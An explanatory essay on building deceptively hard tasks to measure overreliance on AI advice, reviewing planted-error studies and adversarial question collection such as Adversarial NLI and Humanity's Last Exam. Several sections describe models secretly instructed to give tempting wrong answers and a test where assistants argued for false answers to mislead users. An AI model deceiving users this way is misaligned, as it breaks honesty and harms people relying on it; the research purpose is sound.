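# Constructing Deceptively Hard Tasks to Measure Overreliance on AI Assistance

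## What overreliance is and why ordinary tasks cannot measure it

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. A lawyer who files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot invented has overrelied on the chatbot, as has a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole. The opposite mistake, underreliance, means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Psychologists studied both mistakes in pilots and other users of automation decades ago. Interest has revived with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which answer almost any question in fluent prose whether or not the answer is correct. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers for Microsoft, note that the growing demand for human oversight of AI makes users the final check on its failures.

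Overreliance is hard to measure because it shows only when the system is wrong, and current systems are mostly right on everyday questions. A researcher who wants to observe it has to find or build tasks on which the system fails, without making participants suspicious.

### Four outcomes

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace the concept of overreliance through several fields. They find that the term usually covers both accepting a wrong output and handing a system a task that the person should have kept. Most experiments study the acceptance of wrong outputs, because researchers can compare what the person did with a correct answer. Following earlier work, Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling or an attitude.

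Researchers call each question, case or piece of work in such an experiment an item. An item with a single right answer has four possible outcomes.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects or ignores the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

A good user of AI accepts in the top row and rejects in the bottom row, so a test needs cases from both. Someone who rejects everything never overrelies but gets nothing out of the assistant, which is also a failing. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes research in which people made less use of good advice than they could have. Psychologists call reluctance to use a system's advice, even when it is accurate, "algorithm aversion."

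A participant who agrees with the AI's wrong answer counts as overreliant even if they would have made the same mistake alone. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that agreement by itself does not distinguish such a participant from one who gave up a correct answer to follow the AI. Researchers therefore either compare participants with an unaided baseline, which is how well similar people do on the same items without AI, or collect an answer before showing the advice and compute one of several formal scores from the change.

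### Asking people whether they trust AI

Trust and reliance are different things, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a measure of reliance, even though it would be much easier to run. Trust is a state of mind, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects them to act well. It influences what a person intends to do, but so do deadlines, workload and curiosity about what the system can do. A tired employee, for example, may paste in a chatbot's answer despite distrusting it.

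Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested how much a dislike of AI advice affects behaviour. Their paper appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, and Antipov (2026) reported the results in November 2026 in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). In three experiments, more than 1,250 people made investments that could win or lose them real money. Most said at the start that they would rather take financial advice from a human than from an AI. They all then chose a provisional sum, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could revise the sum. Human and AI advisers influenced people about equally. In one experiment, which examined trust separately, people who trusted AI less were more inclined to pick a human adviser, but they were no less influenced by the AI's recommendations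 when they received them.

An earlier poster by the pair, Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, gives more of the mechanics for two experiments with 138 and 578 people. The measure was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final sum − first sum) ÷ (advised sum − first sum)

The average weight of advice was 0.43, which is the weight for someone who first invests 100, hears a recommendation of 200 and ends at 143. Musso (2024), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a conference abstract on 716 participants, concluded that preference and the use of advice are independent. That is too strong, because the poster also reports that people with strong preferences gave more weight to the source they preferred, so "loosely connected" would fit the results better. The typical participant in the smaller experiment only mildly preferred a human adviser, with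 an average of about 57 on a scale where 0 meant a strong preference for an AI, 50 meant indifference and 100 meant a strong preference for a human.

The more serious limit here is that Musso and Kappes measured the influence of the AI's recommendations without examining whether they were accurate or profitable. Someone who moves 43% of the way towards the AI's advice has a weight of advice of 0.43 whatever the advice's quality, though this may well be underreliance if the advice is excellent and is overreliance if it is terrible.

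Other experiments also find only a loose link between how people judge an adviser and how much its advice influences them. In two survey studies, Bertram Malle of Brown University and co-authors found that an AI's advice persuaded people as strongly as a human's, although people consistently trusted the AI less. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants who discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot rated it more rational, trustworthy and convincing than other participants rated a human adviser, but donations did not differ among these two groups and a third with no adviser. Much may depend on whether people have to act on the advice. According to a meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people rate AI and human advice equally highly as bystanders, but prefer human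 advice when they have to act on it.

Trust in AI may help to predict who will overrely on it. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, reports on a Wharton School paper that links high trust to more uncritical adoption of AI answers. But a trust score cannot replace a measurement of the behaviour, partly because the same person will sincerely endorse incompatible statements. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* describes a survey by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, in which 86% of young investors and would-be investors understood the need to check the sources an AI refers to, and 38% were happy to make an investment decision on AI output alone. If both figures cover all respondents, at least 24% held both views.

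### Agreement and sensible deference

People who often go along with an AI are not necessarily overrelying on it, because following a good adviser is sensible. Suppose an assistant answers 96% of questions correctly and a person working alone answers 80% correctly. If the person has no way to tell which of the assistant's answers are wrong, the best policy is to accept all of them, which yields 96% correct answers, compared with 80% from rejecting them all.

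Agreeing with the assistant somewhat less often doesn't show discernment either. Suppose Anna and Ben answer the same 100 questions with an assistant that gets 96 right and 4 wrong. Anna accepts the 96 right answers and rejects the 4 wrong ones. Ben accepts all 4 wrong answers, but wrongly suspects and rejects 4 right ones. Both agree with the assistant 96 times, even though Anna judged every answer correctly and Ben caught none of the errors.

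Only the 4 questions that the assistant got wrong distinguish them. Deferring to the assistant and thinking the matter through lead to the same answer on right-advice items, where the participant sees correct advice. They lead to different answers only on wrong-advice items, so an observer needs those items to tell which of the two the participant was doing.

Averaging over items where the AI's advice is right and items where it is wrong can hide large effects. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, so nobody had a good reason to pick the worse one. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. With equal weight on the two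 conditions, the average effect is a loss of less than five points, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the chatbot had little influence.

Accepting a wrong answer is not always a failure of judgment. Consider a yes-or-no question and a participant who knows that the adviser errs 4% of the time. Before the participant looks at the question, the odds are 24 to 1 that the advice is right. Overriding it is the better bet only if the participant notices something more than 24 times as likely to appear when the advice is wrong as when it is right. Vague unease is not strong enough evidence. If the item contains no sign that strong, accepting the wrong answer was reasonable and does not show a lapse of judgment. Wrong-advice items can still measure judgment, but only if the participant could have found the error with the knowledge and materials at hand.

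### The arithmetic of rare errors

Participants who work with an assistant on ordinary questions may see too little wrong advice to measure their overreliance. Suppose the model errs on 4% of questions, independently from one to the next. A participant who answers 25 questions meets one error on average, but has a 36% chance (0.96^25) of meeting none and a 38% chance of meeting exactly one. With only one error, a person's measured rate of overreliance can only be 0% or 100%.

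To get ten wrong-advice observations per person, the researcher would need about 250 questions. At three minutes each, that is twelve and a half hours of work, nearly all of it on questions that provide no information about overreliance. Even then, the score would be imprecise. If someone accepts half of all wrong answers, a ten-item score has a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points either way.

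Recruiting more people helps less than it seems to. If a hundred participants answer the same 25 questions with the same advice, they all see the same one or two errors. The researcher learns how a hundred people respond to one or two peculiar questions, but not whether they would respond the same way to others. In the 36% of cases where the 25 questions contain no error, the study cannot measure overreliance at all. The problem grows as models improve. At an error rate of 1%, the chance that 25 questions contain no error is 78%, and it takes about 1,000 questions to get ten errors.

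Incident reports cannot show how often people over-rely on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms involving AI, and found that cases of overreliance have grown in number over the past decade and have remained a sustained share of the total. They mention the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. But such a database includes only cases where someone accepted a wrong answer and the harm became public. It leaves out the wrong answers that nobody noticed and those that users quietly corrected, and both counts are needed to calculate a rate of overreliance.

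### Planted failures, before and after language models

Researchers on automation faced this problem long before chatbots and solved it by building failures into their experiments. They called the tendency to favour an automated aid over other evidence automation bias. In an experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants monitored a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the other instruments were always correct and in plain view. The participants without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that the aid failed to announce, which the researchers called errors of omission. They also followed recommendations that contradicted both their training and the instruments, which the researchers called errors of commission. Overreliance, as the table defines it, corresponds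 to errors of commission. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

The design still holds up because the experimenters knew exactly when the aid would fail, participants could discover the failure by looking at the instruments, and a group without the aid showed what people could do unassisted. Around 2020, many studies applied similar logic to AI systems that predict a label. In these studies, a "judge" receives the system's prediction and decides what to do with it.

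Language models fit this arrangement badly, and Ibrahim and colleagues list three gaps. People use these models over many turns, so there may be no single moment of acceptance, and an early suggestion can shape how a person frames everything that follows. The outputs are long texts, and a user may adopt one claim and discard the next, so a yes-or-no score misses most of what happened. The models also serve many purposes, some of which, such as career or relationship advice, have no agreed standard for a right answer.

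Their remedies include tracking adoption turn by turn, comparing a user's draft with the final text, and shifting attention from outputs to outcomes. On the outcome view, overreliance means relying on the model and not achieving what one wanted. This extends the concept to tasks without an answer key, but someone who follows sound advice and has bad luck would also count as overreliant. Because fluent, persuasive text makes quality hard to tell from correctness, Ibrahim and colleagues propose controlled studies with planted errors, which are closer to the old cockpit experiments. Researchers would plot how often people rely on the model against how often it is correct, and record whether people check its output. Using items with one checkable answer avoids the lack of a standard and much of the trouble with partial acceptance, but does not address influence that builds up over a long conversation.

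### A failure that looks routine

Each item in a study of overreliance must be deceptively hard. It must seem routine to the person doing it and look like something the model would get right, but the model must answer it incorrectly and without signs of doubt.

An item that the model answers correctly belongs in the top row of the table and can reveal only underreliance, however many people take part. This is why Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, designed their questions so that the AI advice was wrong, and why Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business case with a misleading spreadsheet.

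An item that the model gets wrong is still a poor measure of overreliance if it looks suspicious to the participant. Chatbots were once notorious for miscounting the letters in a word, and a participant who remembers this will recount by hand when given a letter-counting question. The resulting low rate of overreliance shows that people check when something has warned them to, but it is little evidence of how they handle the hundreds of routine queries they might make in a month of work. An item can also be so hard that the participant accepts the wrong answer for lack of any alternative. Suspicious items understate overreliance and impossible ones overstate it, so a set that mixes the two may produce a plausible average only because the errors offset each other.

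The requirements conflict because the features that cause a model to make errors are often visible to the user. Obscure subject matter, contorted wording and strange formats all make errors more likely, but they also prompt users to look more closely. A researcher who simply gathers questions that a model fails will therefore tend to collect odd ones. The requirements can sometimes still be met together, for two reasons. People are poor at predicting how a model will do in one area from its successes and failures in another, so they misjudge what is hard for it. Models also usually state fabrications as confidently as facts, so the answer itself contains little sign of the error.

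Better models fail less often, so deceptively hard tasks become harder to find. It is hard to predict whether the tasks these models still fail will look routine. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the remaining errors become harder to detect because the output around them is more convincing, which would help disguise the tasks' difficulty. But the remaining failures may equally well occur on increasingly strange questions, which no participant would mistake for routine work.

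## Choosing where the wrong advice comes from

If it is hard to find routine questions that a good model answers wrongly, researchers can make the advice wrong instead. Scripted advice is text that the researchers fix beforehand and present as the AI's. Steered advice comes from a live model with hidden instructions to be right or wrong about each item. The alternative is to rely on natural errors, which a model makes without being told to. To get enough of them, researchers can write new items until they have some that a current model fails, run a model over a large pool of existing questions and keep the ones it misses, or give participants a weaker model that often gets ordinary questions wrong.

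| Source of wrong advice | Realism | Control over the error | Cost | Deception about the advice | Effect of better models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted advice | Depends on the writer | Complete | Low | Yes | Little, though the errors may come to look dated |
| Steered advice | Real conversation, invented error | High, but the wording varies | Low | Yes | Little |
| Natural errors on new items | High | Low | High, because many drafts fail | None needed | Items expire |
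| Items selected from a pool | High | Low | Low if the pool has reliable answers | None needed | Items expire and the search starts again |
| A weaker model | Real errors of an older kind | Low | Low | None if participants know which model it is | None if researchers keep a copy |

Researchers who invent an error know what it is and when it will appear, but they have to defend the claim that a real assistant would make it. They can avoid this by collecting errors that real assistants have made, but then they can't choose which errors they get or when they occur.

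Studies of "AI errors" therefore differ more than the label suggests. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments, including one that injected plausible misinformation into a model's quiz answers, article summaries and travel plans, one that used simulated advice on solving mazes, and one that mixed a chatbot's fabricated answers with correct ones. Comparing acceptance rates across such studies requires considering how the errors were produced.

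### Steered advice: puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026) studied steered advice in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, the Wharton School paper on "cognitive surrender" that Dolan reported on. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes a little thought. In the best-known puzzle of the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

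Participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions, randomly chosen for each puzzle, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed their own final answer. The three experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants in total.

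In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not. The people with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles where its advice was right and 31.5% of those where it was wrong. They were also about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than people without it, even though half of its advice was wrong.

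The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence. Its wrong advice was always the answer people tend to reach by themselves, so some participants who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by an average of 14.3 points across all puzzles, but participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If the advice had no effect on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where participants opened the chat (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So of every 80 wrong answers that participants accepted, roughly 27 replaced a correct answer, and the other 53 were mistakes they would probably have made anyway.

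The second experiment, with 485 people, limited about half of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the assistant, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It barely changed how often people who asked for advice followed it when it was wrong (74.6% without the limit, 72.3% with it). Correct advice offset much of the effect of the time pressure. Under the limit, people who used the assistant at least twice got 71.3% of the puzzles right when its advice was correct.

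In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce surrender to the AI, though the study cannot separate the effects of the two. The motivated group was also more accurate without the assistant, at 64.2% compared with 42.4% in the control group. With wrong advice, accuracy was 45.5% in the motivated group and 30.7% in the control group. These scores are 18.7 and 11.7 points below each group's unaided accuracy. Each participant did only one puzzle unaided, so the difference between these gaps could be chance, but there is no sign that motivated people lost less to wrong advice. They seem to have rejected more of it at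 least partly because they were working harder on the puzzles in general.

Puzzles like these probably overstate everyday reliance in one respect. When an assistant gives the answer a person already had in mind, nothing prompts them to check it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a train connection usually has no guess for it to confirm, and may notice if the reply conflicts with what they know.

In other respects, the puzzles may understate everyday reliance. A participant can check an answer in under a minute with school arithmetic, whereas checking a summary of a tax rule might take an hour. Some participants may have seen similar puzzles before and recognised the trap. An attentive user also has good reason to distrust an assistant that is wrong half the time, but not a chatbot that is nearly always right. These biases run in opposite directions and nobody has measured their sizes here,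 so the 79.8% is not a usable estimate of everyday reliance. The 27-point loss is more informative, but it also describes only short problems that are easy to check.

Unlike a fixed script, steering lets participants phrase their own questions and decide whether to consult the assistant at all. It can also be used on items the model could easily solve, so it still works as models improve. One weakness is that a model instructed to be wrong may stand by its answer when a participant asks, "Are you sure?", whereas a model that erred naturally may correct itself.

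### Scripted advice: aliens, paperclips and faulty plans

The wrong answers in the puzzle study were ones that people often reach on their own. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by choosing wrong recommendations at random from many possible answers. A participant was unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance, so agreement with the AI was much better evidence of its influence.

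Participants played a doctor treating aliens during a 20-minute shift. Each patient was a logic puzzle in which symptoms and a set of rules led to a medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. During the first ten minutes, every fourth question was a "probe question" with a deliberately wrong recommendation. The researchers counted an answer as overreliance if it matched a recommendation that was not the best one. They called the half of the 147 participants with the higher rates of overreliance "overreliers."

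Two probe questions, which participants reached in about six minutes, were enough to sort them into the two halves with 92% accuracy. Adding their response times, personality scores and general rate of agreement with the AI did not improve the classification. In a second experiment, the researchers used two probes to decide what help to give each person. Overreliers became more accurate when they saw no recommendation in cases where the AI was uncertain.

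Easy probe questions distinguished people better than hard ones. Many people rely on the AI for hard questions, so accepting its wrong answer is weak evidence about any of them. On an easy question, the people who accept a wrong answer are mostly those who do not check. This is consistent with the case for deceptively hard items, which have a different aim. An easy probe identifies people who barely look at the advice, but it cannot show how a more careful person would handle an error that a quick look misses. Errors of that kind are the most likely to go unnoticed in skilled work.

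The label "overrelier" is also relative, since half of any sample will qualify, however careful its members are. The 92% applies to behaviour within one short session. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that overreliance depends on the task and the day, so they want to measure it each time.

The quality of scripted advice depends on its answer key, the list of answers the researchers count as correct. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Some had a chatbot that used their earlier conversations or survey answers, and others had one with no personal information. On the last day, participants listed alternative uses for a paperclip, with the help of 20 ready-made AI suggestions. The researchers had classed ten as plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten as impossible, such as slicing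 bread. They measured overreliance by counting the impossible uses in each participant's list.

People with a personalised chatbot did not include more impossible uses than the other participants, but several of the "impossible" uses are debatable. A magnetised paperclip can serve as a compass needle, and a paperclip will weigh down a sheet of paper in still air. A participant who accepted those suggestions may have known that they work, even though the answer key lists them as impossible.

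The payment scheme causes a bigger problem. Akbulut and colleagues promised participants 10 cents for each plausible use, up to 20 uses, and another $2 if all 20 were plausible. They also said that copying suggestions carried no penalty. Someone who could think of only 15 good uses therefore had good reason to add five doubtful ones. (Everyone got the full bonus, but participants did not know that while they were writing.) The task therefore measures willingness to pad a list as well as belief in the AI's suggestions. The suggestions were also the same whichever chatbot a person had used, so the result is weak evidence that personalisation does not affect overreliance.

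Longer outputs allow subtler errors. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans each contained one planted error: a mistaken step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. The researchers tried to write errors that could come from misreading the task or from incomplete reasoning, and avoided blatant ones. Every participant saw the same plans and drafts, so the researchers could compare four versions of the interface. Asking people to identify an assumption behind the plan reduced overreliance the most. The study could not show which kind of error is hardest to catch, because each kind appeared in only one task and the tasks differed in other ways.

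### Items that a model missed

Two studies of human–AI complementarity took AI errors from a large pool. Complementarity means that people and AI together do better than either alone, which requires people to catch at least some of the AI's mistakes.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) began with 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models, which expert raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual participants. The researchers then selected the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It judged only 60.5% of these correctly, making about 111 natural errors.

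Different groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Showing its evidence, reasoning and verdicts raised participants' accuracy from 71.3% to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but lowered it significantly below the unaided 61.5% when the fact-checker was wrong. Showing search results and quoted evidence without a verdict helped when the fact-checker was right (79.3%) and did no harm when it was wrong (64.0%). Later, when the pool of participants had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with its confidence score made participants less accurate than they were unaided.

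These are real errors on real text, and the unaided baseline shows that the AI's verdict made people less accurate. But the selection left out the most deceptive cases. The fact-checker made about 236 errors in the whole set, and about 125 of them were on sentences outside the selected 280, where it was more confident. The selection suited Jain and colleagues, who wanted to know how to help people where an AI is unsure, but a study of deceptively hard items would start with the other 125 errors.

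*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on 1,886 items from nine existing datasets covering reading comprehension, graduate-level science, factual questions and detecting deceptive assistants. The researchers ran GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 20 times on each item and again selected the items with the lowest confidence. For 122 of these, they compared people working alone with people who saw the model's two most likely answers and a brief explanation of each.

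| | Working alone | With the model's top two answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **46 items the model got right** | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| **76 items the model got wrong** | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (not significant) |

This asymmetry is not strong evidence of overreliance, though Xu and colleagues interpret it that way. Seeing the right answer helps people, and there is no reason to expect the same gain when the model's main answer is wrong. Participants did no worse than they would have done alone, whereas they did do worse with the fact-checker's verdicts. The adoption rates are more relevant, since participants adopted a suggestion 61.0% of the time when the model was wrong and 77.0% when it was right. But these rates are also weak evidence of misplaced trust, because people working alone got only 19.3% of the items the model got wrong right, so most had no correct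 answer to give up. Participants who rejected the suggestions were right only 28.9% of the time.

Such items are too hard for the participants, and a pool will contain many of them unless researchers also select items that people can answer correctly. In the larger test set from the same study, the model got 31.1% of items wrong, but only 8.9% of all items were ones that the model got wrong and people got right. More than two thirds of the model's errors were therefore of little use for measuring overreliance. In one collection of factual questions, people got 12 items right that the model got wrong, and all 12 were simple questions that a single search could answer.

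Selecting questions the model gets wrong also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that 1% of a pool's official answers are wrong and that the model errs on 4% of questions. Nearly all the questions with a wrong official answer will look like model errors, making up about a fifth of its apparent errors. A participant who accepts the model's answer on one of these questions has not made a mistake.

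### New items and weaker models

Writing new items avoids some of these difficulties. New items cannot have been in the model's training data, as questions from public collections may have been, and researchers can aim for tasks that look ordinary and that a competent person can do. Dell'Acqua and colleagues used a consulting case of this kind. Participants receive whatever the model produces, so researchers do not have to lie about the advice. But researchers also give up control over the advice, because the same question may get a wrong answer for one participant and a right one for the next. A new release of the model may also solve the item before the study is finished.

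With a weaker model, researchers can again get errors easily, even on ordinary questions. They can download one with public weights and keep it for years. But a study with a model from 2023 measures how people handle the mistakes models made in 2023, which may be easier to spot than a current model's because they occur on simpler questions and the prose around them is less convincing. Participants who know the model is old may distrust it more than the one they use at work. If the researchers present it as current, the study still involves deception.

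### Are planted errors easier to spot than real ones?

The main objection to scripted and steered advice is that invented errors may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. If so, acceptance rates partly reflect how well the researchers invent errors.

Either bias is possible. A false step in an otherwise sound text may stand out, and a wrong answer chosen at random may not resemble any mistake a model would make. But a researcher can also choose the most tempting error available, as Shaw and Nave did, and remove inconsistencies that would reveal a real error. Ghosh and colleagues carried each faulty plan over into the draft so that participants could not find the error by comparing the two. They acknowledge that real systems may add or remove errors between plan and draft.

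The studies of selected items provide indirect evidence that randomly placed errors are too easy to catch. Natural errors tended to fall on items that people also found harder. People working alone got 71.3% of sentences right where the fact-checker was right and 61.5% where it was wrong. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 43.5% and 19.3%. Assigning wrong advice at random breaks this connection, so more errors fall on items where participants can catch them. Both sets contained only items on which the AI had low confidence, so the pattern may be weaker for confident errors.

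*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) reports an experiment comparing decision aids that erred on the cases people find hardest, on the cases people find easiest, or at random. This is close to the comparison needed here, but it concerns only which cases the aid gets wrong, and two wrong answers to the same question may also differ in how convincing they are.

Some evidence suggests that steered errors can be hard to spot. Xu and colleagues included conversations from Web of Lies, a Google DeepMind test in which some assistants had instructions to argue for false answers. Readers who knew to look for suspicious behaviour judged 73.3% of the conversations correctly by majority vote. Calling every conversation suspicious would have scored about 67%, since about two thirds were deceptive. However, the researchers had kept only deceptive conversations in which the user abandoned a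 correct answer or lost much of their confidence in it, so the result reflects steering at its most effective.

A direct test would compare two wrong answers to the same question, one that a model gave naturally and one that researchers wrote or steered a model into giving. Researchers would show each answer to a random half of the participants. Repeating this over several dozen questions would show how much the acceptance rates differ and for which kinds of error.

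Planted errors are good enough for comparing two groups of people or two interfaces, provided that some participants accept them and others reject them. Estimating how often people accept a real assistant's mistakes requires natural errors. For most studies of that kind, the best compromise is to record a model's natural error and show every participant the same text, which also keeps the item usable after new models are released. Participants then cannot ask follow-up questions or choose whether to consult the assistant, so studying those decisions still requires a live model.

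## Collecting questions that a live model gets wrong

The usual way to get natural errors on new items is adversarial data collection, in which people write questions, try them on a live model, and keep the ones it gets wrong. Computer scientists developed the method to build harder tests and better training data for language models. They were not studying the people who use the models, so the method needs some changes before it produces deceptively hard items.

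### The write-and-test loop

A writer starts from source material, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, and drafts a question and its correct answer. The model responds within seconds. If it answers correctly, the writer revises the question and tries again, until the model fails or the writer runs out of attempts. Other people then check the answer, and the researchers keep the question only if these checkers agree with the writer. *AUDITA (2026)*, a test of question answering about audio recordings, states the usual aim, which is to write questions that are hard for computers but relatively easy for people.

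Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran a large version of this loop. Each writer received a short passage and had to write a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the passage. The model then predicted which of the three it was, and the writer saw the probability it gave each. Writers had five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. When they fooled the model, they explained why they thought it had failed. Two other people checked the statement, and a third broke ties. Writers earned a standard rate, plus a bonus for each statement that fooled the model and passed the check.

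Paying the bonus only after the check is essential, because the easiest way for a writer to appear to fool the model is to get the answer wrong themselves. In the second and third rounds, the checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors, so without the check about half of the collected questions would have been bad.

The feedback writers see also affects the questions they produce. A writer who watches the probability of the right answer fall from 90% to 60% knows that the last change helped and will probably make more changes like it. The feedback makes failures easier to find, but a writer who stops at the first failure may end up with many questions that the model only just gets wrong and might get right on another run.

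### From quiz writers to Dynabench

Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, recruited people who write questions for Quizbowl, an academic quiz. A moderator reads clues aloud, from hard to easy, and players interrupt when they know the answer. As a writer typed, the screen showed the computer's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. One question, whose answer was Johannes Brahms, began with a clue that named Karl Ferdinand Pohl. Pohl appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article, and the computer got the answer at once. The writer replaced the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the computer guessed Chopin.

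The writers could give up and submit a question that did not fool the computer. The researchers awarded prizes for questions used in live matches between people and computers, so a winning question also had to work in a quiz. In a trial with 60 of the new questions and 60 regular ones from a national school championship, players got 89.7% of the new questions and 84.2% of the regular ones right, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the new ones earlier. A computer system that had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on regular questions lost 300–30 to a comparable team on new ones, although the writers had been working against a different system.

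These questions are close to deceptively hard, since people found them no harder than the usual kind. But the people in the trial were experienced quiz players, and most others would find "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein" an odd way to introduce Brahms.

Adversarial NLI added successive rounds. After each one, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and had the writers try to fool it. The first target was BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In later rounds, the researchers used several copies of a stronger model, RoBERTa, and picked one at random for each turn so that writers could not exploit the weaknesses of a single copy. Writers made an average of 3.4 tries per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the others.

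In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had people write questions whose answer was a phrase in a given passage. They paid writers $2 for a task of up to five questions that beat the model, and each task took 9 to 12 minutes on average. Writers saw the on-screen advice "Ask hard questions to stand a chance." Of the three models used, the stronger ones led to questions that were somewhat harder for people too. At least one of three other people could give a matching answer to 88% of the questions written against the weakest model and 83% of those written against the strongest.

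*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public website, starting with four tasks. The most useful result for studies of reliance comes from the sentiment task, in which the model judges whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. Some writers invented sentences from scratch, while others edited sentences from real product or service reviews. The edited sentences were more varied in their language, and Kiela and colleagues judged editing to be the better method.

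| Collection | What people wrote | Number of items | How often they fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Quiz questions | 1,213, by 115 writers | No rate, since writers could also submit questions that the computer answered |
| Nie and colleagues | Statements about a passage | About 169,000, including about 16,000 confirmed errors | 18.3%, 8.1% and 8.6% in successive rounds, counting only confirmed errors |
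| Bartolo and colleagues | Questions about a passage | 36,000 | 59.4%, 47.1% and 44.0% against successively stronger models, before other people checked |
| Kiela and colleagues | Four kinds of text | 19,975 to 170,294 per task | 33% to 44%, counting only confirmed errors |

The rates are not comparable across rows, because the tasks, models and ways of counting differ. Within each of the middle two rows, however, writers fooled the first model more often than the later ones. The 33% that Kiela and colleagues give for Dynabench's largest task probably describes only the newest round, because nearly all of the task's 170,294 items come from Adversarial NLI, where the confirmed rate was 9.5% overall. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1 to write and check, which is not very expensive for research data. Examples in two ordinary collections of the same kind cost $0.50 and $0.64.

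### Filtering and Humanity's Last Exam

The alternative is to filter a pool of finished questions, keeping only those the model gets wrong. The writers work without the model, so they are less likely to distort a question just to make the model fail. But researchers are limited to the failures the pool happens to contain.

The best-known recent example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, tested their questions on several leading models before submitting them. They could change a question and try again, so the method is not pure filtering. Of over 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 produced a question that the models got wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked these questions in two rounds. The prize money was $500,000,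 with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

Such rewards attract experts and encourage them to write the hardest question they can. One question was how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Almost nobody in an ordinary sample of participants could answer it, and they could not easily check the model's answer either, because the rules required questions that a quick internet search would not solve. The question also looks difficult, so a sensible person would expect an assistant to struggle with it. Recruiting specialists would bring in participants who could answer such questions, but each specialist could answer only the few in their own field.

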